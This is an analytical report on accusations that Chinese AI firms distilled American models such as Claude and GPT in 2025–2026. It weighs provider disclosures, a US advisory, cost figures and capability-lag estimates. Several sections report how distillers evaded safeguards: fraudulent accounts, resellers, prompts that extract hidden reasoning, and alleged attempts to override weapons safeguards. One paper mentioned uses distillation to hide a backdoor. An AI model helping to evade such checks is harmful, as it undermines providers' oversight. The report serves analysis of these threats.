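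On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee another memo, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences and believed DeepSeek was preparing R1's successor this way. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI released the memo publicly. According to its summary, DeepSeek employees reached the models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, and may also have tried to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The summary doesn't give the number of accounts or requests, whereas Anthropic published figures for the DeepSeek traffic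 it had detected the same year.

The memo makes the earlier accusation somewhat more believable, since a company that evaded OpenAI's restrictions in 2025 may well have done so in 2024. But the memo mostly concerns conduct after R1's release, so it can't show how DeepSeek made R1. FDD also mentions that some developers accused DeepSeek of training its updated R1, released in mid-2025, on Google's Gemini.

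As politicians and analysts repeated the accusation, they often dropped the qualifications. In its press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China wrote that its report "reveals" DeepSeek's unlawful use of training material. A year later, in written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, then pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. The external data described in the paper includes web pages and competition problems, but according to the paper, the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's own models.

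### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek's researchers addressed the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s news report. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text there.

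The expanded text of *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's pretraining data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI models. It adds that DeepSeek did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, compiled in December 2025, repeats these statements and also quotes a statement that DeepSeek obtains some datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. A supplier could have used GPT to produce its examples, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge.

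These denials cover pretraining and the reasoning examples, but not V3's fine-tuning data, whose origin the R1 paper doesn't describe. R1 depends on that data. DeepSeek reused parts of it among R1's 200,000 non-reasoning examples, and used V3, which had been trained on it, to tidy up early reasoning traces, judge some of the answers and generate the comparisons for one of R1's reward models. If V3's fine-tuning data had included OpenAI's outputs, they would have influenced R1 to some degree, even if every statement to the referees was true.

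Outside researchers mostly found the reply persuasive. Huan Sun, of Ohio State University, told *Nature* that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had no OpenAI examples in its training, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed DeepSeek's recipe could work without them. Replications cannot confirm that DeepSeek followed that recipe, however, and because the company has not published its training data, the referees had to take its word for what the data contained. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique on a blog of *Nature*'s publisher, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

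### Did R1's reasoning come from o1?

The best evidence against this is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model, before any fine-tuning, and applied only reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem 16 times and received rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It saw no example solutions at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

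| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before adding any reasoning examples, has nearly all of R1's mathematical ability and does better than R1 on science questions. If OpenAI's outputs helped R1 after that stage, they probably helped with writing, following instructions and practical coding, where R1 improved most. These improvements don't prove that OpenAI's outputs helped, because DeepSeek also ran more reinforcement learning and used human annotators.

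The V3 base model may have already picked up OpenAI's way of reasoning. DeepSeek gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so the web pages it was trained on could have contained GPT-4's worked solutions but not o1's. DeepSeek also tested this possibility on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. This shows that a model can learn to reason better without training on o1's outputs. However, the model is small, its score is far below R1's, and its pretraining data may have included text from other AI systems.

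All of this relies on DeepSeek having described its training honestly. Anyone can download R1-Zero and check its scores, but the weights don't come with a record of how DeepSeek produced them.

The fact that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning is a weaker argument in DeepSeek's defence, since Huang and colleagues got around this by having o1-mini write out full solutions. The executive who spoke of circumvented guardrails may have meant something similar, or a trick that exposed the raw traces. The two methods would differ greatly in value. Huang and colleagues' student model scored far below R1 on AIME, so such prompts alone probably wouldn't have produced R1.

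Traffic from DeepSeek to OpenAI's API doesn't necessarily mean distillation either. DeepSeek's paper reports using GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers in two benchmarks and GPT-4o to label answers in safety tests. Such benchmarks take thousands of requests, which might explain some accounts but probably not the "large amount of data" in Bloomberg's report. The paper also says that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so it uses OpenAI's published scores for the full o1. That is some evidence of limited access, though a developer using disguised accounts would be unlikely to mention them in a paper.

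### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

A DeepSeek model could introduce itself as ChatGPT even if DeepSeek had not deliberately distilled ChatGPT. Since late 2022, the web has contained many ChatGPT conversations, and in many of them ChatGPT says it is an AI made by OpenAI. A base model trained on those pages can learn that an assistant usually answers this way when asked its name. This explanation is quite plausible because DeepSeek has said that its web data included answers written by OpenAI models.

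Whether R1 gives its own name or another model's proves little about whether it was trained on that model's outputs. Its fine-tuning data included "self-cognition" examples, which teach a model what to say about itself. A few of these can replace the wrong name with the right one, whatever the rest of the data contained.

### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek's low reported costs added to the suspicion. FDD argues that the distillation allegation contradicts those costs, since DeepSeek may have relied on advanced Western models instead of its own hardware. News reports have cited two figures, about $6 million and about $300,000. The smaller figure comes from the R1 paper.

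| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is the cost of turning an existing base model into R1. Scientific American puts the cost of the base model at roughly another $6 million, and that of rival models at tens of millions.

The $6 million is believable without any help from OpenAI. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

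6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a model the size of DeepSeek's on the same amount of text should cost about $4.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. That is about what DeepSeek reported, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's models wrote some of its fine-tuning examples.

Both figures cover only the rented chip time of the final training runs, not salaries, chip purchases, or earlier research. For R1, that research included experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips and failed attempts with smaller models and other training methods. The figures don't conflict with the House committee's allegation, reported by CTech, that DeepSeek has at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, because the committee was describing everything the company owned, while R1 needed 512 chips for about twelve days.

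Distillation doesn't explain DeepSeek's low cost figures very well. Buying reasoning traces might have let DeepSeek skip R1-Zero and save about $200,000, which is tiny compared with the gap between its costs and its rivals'. Distillation could have saved much more on research and human annotation, but neither figure includes those costs.

### Which records would settle the dispute

People working for DeepSeek probably collected OpenAI outputs in breach of OpenAI's terms. The companies' allegations are fairly specific, and OpenAI has repeated them for more than a year, but it is a competitor and the account records have not been published. It seems unlikely that R1's reasoning came mainly from o1, given R1-Zero and the replications. It is not known whether OpenAI's answers were used in V3's fine-tuning and, through it, reached R1.

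OpenAI and Microsoft hold the logs of the blocked accounts, which should show which models the users queried, when, and with what prompts. That should be enough to tell whether the users were running benchmarks, grading answers or collecting worked solutions. Payment and network records might tie the accounts to DeepSeek's staff. DeepSeek holds the fine-tuning datasets for V3 and R1, and presumably its contracts with data suppliers. Finding the logged answers in those datasets would prove that DeepSeek had trained on them.

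It would still not show how much the answers helped. To measure that, someone would have to remove them and train the model again. If the answers appeared only in R1's own fine-tuning data, repeating that part of the training would cost about $82,000 at DeepSeek's prices.

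## What evidence is there of large distillation campaigns in 2026?

The dispute over R1 depended on account records that OpenAI and Microsoft never published. In 2026, American companies began to publish figures for the traffic they had traced to Chinese developers. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and Claude's answer, and in September it reported about 190 million more. The logs behind these figures remain private, but the disclosures are now detailed enough to compare with one another, with the US government's accusations, and with what Chinese researchers have published about their own work.

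### Anthropic's February disclosure

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, which targeted agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek had used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek's requests concerned reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and finding "censorship-safe" ways to handle politically sensitive questions.

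Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts to each other through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It attributed accounts to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It says it used the metadata to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions, but it hasn't published the metadata.

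Even if the attributions are right, heavy use of Claude isn't necessarily distillation. As evidence of distillation, Anthropic cites variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, that arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is hard to explain except as a way to make training data. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but this is weaker evidence because plenty of ordinary customers would have switched quickly too.

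Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of coordinated harvesting in February. Google did so in a threat report on AI misuse, and OpenAI in its memo to the House committee. Just Security treats the OpenAI memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The memo adds some support because OpenAI was monitoring its own traffic, but OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the developers they accuse.

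### Alibaba and the September report

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), the company alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

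Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
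| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic chose the periods, and the short ones may be the busiest days it saw, so the averages are not a reliable ranking.

Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges overlaps with the figure in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the 151 million do not appear in the letter's count. If they all took place after 5 June, Alibaba's traffic averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day until the end of July, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. If some took place earlier, Anthropic must have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators. The September report mentions a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so a steep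 rise is possible, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

The totals also include a lot of traffic that did not directly produce new training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure. This is ordinary engineering work, though Anthropic forbids Chinese customers to use Claude for it. Most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning up reasoning traces it had already collected. Coding agents send many requests to finish a single task. There are therefore fewer useful examples than exchanges, perhaps far fewer.

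Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, mostly to Claude Opus. It allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek allegedly selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code. The forwarded material included surveillance footage from Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database.

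According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, without showing Claude's answers to the customers. This would ease the shortage of prompts that Lambert describes, because a company with many users gets new prompts every day.

Some of these claims concern events inside the Chinese companies that an API provider would not normally see. Anthropic probably knows about them partly because the companies' engineers used Claude for the work. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor its training. The engineers' conversations with Claude would be much stronger evidence of purpose than traffic patterns, but Anthropic quotes very little from them.

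### Resellers

Most of this traffic came through proxy resellers, which hold many accounts with American providers. Anthropic reported in February that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

Most resellers do not exist mainly for distillation. Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the market, lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among their customers. Customers may pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free trial credits and share one subscription among several people. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

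Resellers make it harder to interpret a provider's figures. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, warns that a reseller's involvement doesn't prove that every customer is distilling. Several companies may also share a reseller. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that attributes a whole network of accounts to one company will overstate that company's traffic.

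A provider can also miss distillation entirely. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from other people's use of Claude. The requests came from ordinary users, so they would not have looked like distillation. Buyers also take some risk because, according to Uren, some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly supply a cheaper one.

Anthropic believes MiniMax went further and set up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. Anthropic's published reason is that the service offers only its own and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. That is suspicious, but reselling Claude can be profitable without collecting conversations. The choice of models also doesn't show what MiniMax did with any conversations it collected.

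### Disclosures since September

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The company first saw this activity in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations. Anthropic says several Chinese companies did something similar with Claude.

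In November, OpenAI followed this with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a general description of its defences. Citing it, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI shuts down thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks. This shows that OpenAI thinks the problem is large, but not how much text the accounts had collected. Opening new accounts may also be cheap for a reseller.

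Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls its evidence early. The company can only measure the distillers it detects, so a distiller that switched to buying transcripts would look like one that had stopped.

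### The US government's advisory

In April, according to PC Gamer, the White House stated in a memo that the US government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a much more detailed advisory, AA26-251A, accusing six companies. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to the water industry, lists them. The details below come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

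| Company | Alleged period | American models | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | agent skills, question answering, writing |
| Moonshot | from mid-2025 | 18 models, including versions of Claude and GPT | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | improvements to Qwen |
| MiniMax | not reported | Claude | reasoning traces, data for reinforcement learning |
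| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | not reported | reasoning, coding |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | billions of tokens of output |

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its covert use on this scale. They write that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. That claim depends on how much of each model's training relied on American outputs, which a count of requests cannot measure. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis otherwise highly critical of Chinese distillation, Cheung (2026) concludes that distillation's role is "not decisive".

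The advisory partly supports Anthropic's account. Five of the six companies it names also appear in Anthropic's September report, published two days later. But Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may be repeating some of what it told them. They must have had other sources, since they accuse StepFun, which Anthropic does not mention, and describe the targeting of models from four American companies.

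According to CyberScoop, the agencies list Claude Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this in its report. Anthropic writes that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese companies targeted its Opus models. The only distillation attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which tried to collect the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Moonshot might have reached Fable in a way that Anthropic missed or chose not to disclose.

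CyberScoop also reports that the agencies list Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to generate training data for models including R1. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can't have contributed to the original R1. The claim may refer to DeepSeek's later models. It doesn't settle whether R1 learned its reasoning from o1.

The agencies add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out data obtained through distillation. The figure covers only chip time, so it must exclude any data DeepSeek bought, but at API prices a fine-tuning dataset as large as R1's would have added little to the cost.

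### What Chinese papers and documents show

Evidence that does not depend on the accusers comes mainly from Chinese publications. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, with software to automate the process and specialist workers to prepare the data.

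Huang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, trained a Qwen model on answers from o1. Researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such work. In the most relevant example, an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring it, and training smaller Qwen models on it.

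This confirms that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and have the skills to do it well, but not that they run covert campaigns. The researchers publicly named the teacher model and described their procedure, and Huang and colleagues used thousands of examples, not millions. Researchers elsewhere do similar work. The Alibaba paper shows that one of the accused companies trained Qwen models on a competitor's outputs, but it isn't evidence of the campaign that Anthropic reports a year later, which involved a different provider and allegedly used fake accounts.

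Reuters also looked for government involvement. Eight Chinese agencies published a policy in January 2026 that encourages manufacturers to use distillation, but the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. The agencies may be encouraging companies to shrink Chinese models for use in factories, which would not require outputs from American models.

Cheung read dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found several with military or police connections. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, generated eight answers to each question with OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Members of a military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code. These papers are good evidence of military interest in distillation, but they describe small experiments with old teacher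 models. Cheung points out that publication in China often takes one or two years, so current work may be much more advanced.

Cheung also cites papers as evidence that Chinese researchers are trying to hide distillation. One of these papers is about a backdoor attack in federated learning, where one of the many participants training a shared model secretly plants a flaw in it. The researchers used distillation to make the flaw harder to detect, not to conceal where a model's abilities came from. For three other papers, including one on removing watermarks, Cheung's footnote gives the title of a paper on a different subject, so Cheung's claims about them are hard to check.

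Cheung also cites a study led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Qwen-Max's output identified it as Claude and DeepSeek-V3's output named OpenAI as its creator. These wrong names are weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since models also learn such names from web text. Cheung thinks the study supports a statement by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that the government has found American watermarks in many Chinese models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's text, and finding one would be much stronger evidence than a wrong name. Cheung does not identify the Chinese models or the test used to detect watermarks in them.

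### How China and the companies have responded

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's April claim "pure slander", and after the September advisory an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitment.

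The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's questions about the June letter, and The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. This leaves Anthropic's most detailed claims without a specific rebuttal, although silence isn't an admission. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, could easily say whether they ever sent customers' requests to Claude.

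### What each claim rests on

| Claim | Basis | What would allow others to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on GPT outputs | their own publications | anyone can read the papers |
| Chinese companies collected Claude's answers through disguised accounts | Anthropic's private logs | an independent audit of the logs and attributions |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers with Claude | Anthropic's private logs | matching records from customers or routing services |
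| OpenAI's models were the target of a campaign in July 2026 | OpenAI's private logs | an independent audit |
| The Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns | undisclosed US intelligence or inference | release of the underlying evidence |
| Many Chinese models contain American watermarks | undisclosed US government findings | the names of the models and the test used |

Large covert campaigns to distill Claude very probably took place. Anthropic has named companies, dates and methods in a letter to senators and in public reports, where a serious error would harm the company, and OpenAI describes similar behaviour on its own systems. The exact totals are less certain because they depend on how Anthropic attributes shared accounts and what it counts as distillation.

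The evidence for government involvement is weaker. The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and CyberScoop reports that they see tacit encouragement from Beijing but not direction. Provider logs could hardly show what officials in Beijing knew, so the claim of awareness must rest on unreleased intelligence or on the agencies' general view of how Chinese companies deal with the state.

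## How much of Chinese developers' progress is due to distillation?

Anthropic's figures indicate how much of Claude's output Chinese developers may have collected, but not how much that output improved their models. A US official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but several people who work closely with such models think it matters much less.

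### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag. They take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the choice of score. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. It borrows a method from educational testing, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is

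score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all these numbers together from the known results, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts.

By this measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is typical. It scored 145.1, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, almost seven months earlier. The scores have a margin of error of about two points, enough to change such a lag by a couple of months.

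In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), compared K3 with American models on two indexes, ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and got very different results. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58% of its index's weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and K3 is strong at both. But K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

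The newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), used a third index, also from Artificial Analysis, and counted time from when a model's weights became public.

| Model | Index | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 130 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
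| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |

K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but its lag had grown to 93 days. On average, the best Chinese models are therefore probably two to six months behind what American companies sell. They may be further behind what those companies have internally, since Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a model stronger than K3, in February.

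### Why a narrowing gap doesn't reveal its cause

From Epoch AI's chart, SCSP estimates that the gap between US and Chinese models was roughly 26 ECI points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Its later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3 puts the gap at five points. SCSP warns that convergence alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

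The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that distillation narrowed the gap. Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, and of the campaigns the US agencies have dated, only DeepSeek's had started by then. The gap widened over the rest of that year, as more companies allegedly began distilling. This is far from conclusive, because Chinese developers could have trained on ChatGPT's answers earlier without anyone noticing, and American progress also sped up in 2025. But a developer can have a short lag without a covert campaign. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, though Meta had far more chips than Moonshot.

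scaling01 lists several other explanations for fast catch-up. Following is easier than leading, because the leader has already found out what works. Popular benchmarks test skills that reinforcement learning can improve quickly. An analyst who looks only at the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories will also see faster progress than one who looks at all of them. And if American companies hold back their strongest models, the public gap shrinks without any Chinese progress at all.

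The same article uses the speed of progress to estimate when large-scale distillation began. On the Intelligence Index, leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 considers this a weak estimate, and rightly, because the catch-up mostly disappears on ECI.

Skills that American providers withhold may be a better clue. Claude and GPT refuse many requests about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a distiller would collect few good examples of either. Zhipu reports that its GLM-5.2 comes close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks, but the model only matches the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Heavy distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a lot of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. The institute's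 tests are also unusually long, which puts any weaker model at a disadvantage.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay asks how Chinese developers compete with so little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a similar advantage for the US as a whole over China, at nine to one.

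A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can try to invent better methods, copy the rival's methods, or train on the rival's outputs. Epoch AI mainly argues that none of these closes the gap unless it helps the smaller developer more than the rival. If both become twice as efficient, the rival still has ten times as much effective compute.

Chinese laboratories invent important methods. DeepSeek's GRPO, for example, is a form of reinforcement learning that uses relatively little compute, and many others have adopted it. But most of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments, and a richer company can run more of them. It can also pay more for researchers, and some inventions save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI therefore suspects that any advantage from invention goes to richer companies.

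Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. However, American companies can also copy Chinese methods, especially published ones. A developer that learns a rival's method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works.

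Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. Besides the models distilled from R1 and Olmo 3, it cites people's preference for GPT-5 over GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. From this evidence, it guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, for instance, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would perform as if it had 40%, and the rival would still have 2.5 times as much.

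The estimate has several weak points, some of which the essay admits:

- It relies on small models that learned from larger ones. Kimi K3 is enormous, and no published experiment has measured what a developer saves when the student is about as large as its teacher.
- Olmo 3 saved training tokens and GPT-5 mini saves parameters. Neither saving converts directly into compute.
- OpenAI made GPT-5 mini by distilling its own model, so American companies benefit from the technique as well. By Epoch AI's own test, that part of the gain cancels out. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger outside teacher for its largest model, however, so some of the advantage remains.
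- The tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, much of which goes to experiments. Distillation may save a lot in training and much less on experiments. The comparison also leaves out Alibaba, which is far richer than MiniMax or Zhipu.

Epoch AI also has a simpler explanation for the stable lag, which is that the ratio of American to Chinese compute probably hasn't changed much. On that view, distillation may help Chinese developers avoid falling further behind the frontier without helping them catch up.

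### From exchanges to tokens

The campaigns Anthropic reported are large enough to matter, at least in volume. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert assumed each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The 16.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February would then total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert compared this with the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, and thought a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable.

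The table applies his assumption to Anthropic's later figures as well.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16.4 million | 160–410 | 8–21 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 290–720 | 14–36 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,500–3,800 | 76–189 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 120–300 | 6–15 |

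These numbers could easily be several times too high. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 each, and the examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students averaged 5,355. The count is even less reliable for coding agents, because an agent typically resends the whole session with every request, so most of the tokens in a late request are repeats. If a session takes 50 requests, the 28.8 million exchanges behind Alibaba's 720 billion tokens in the spring amount to 576,000 sessions. That is still about six times as many as Raoof and colleagues used to train their coding agents.

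For Alibaba's later total, the upper estimate is 3.8 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the 18 trillion on which the company pretrained Qwen2.5. The price doesn't rule this out, since that many tokens would cost about $94 million at $25 per million output tokens, and resellers charge much less. But Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, and it's hard to believe that so much of the traffic was new training text.

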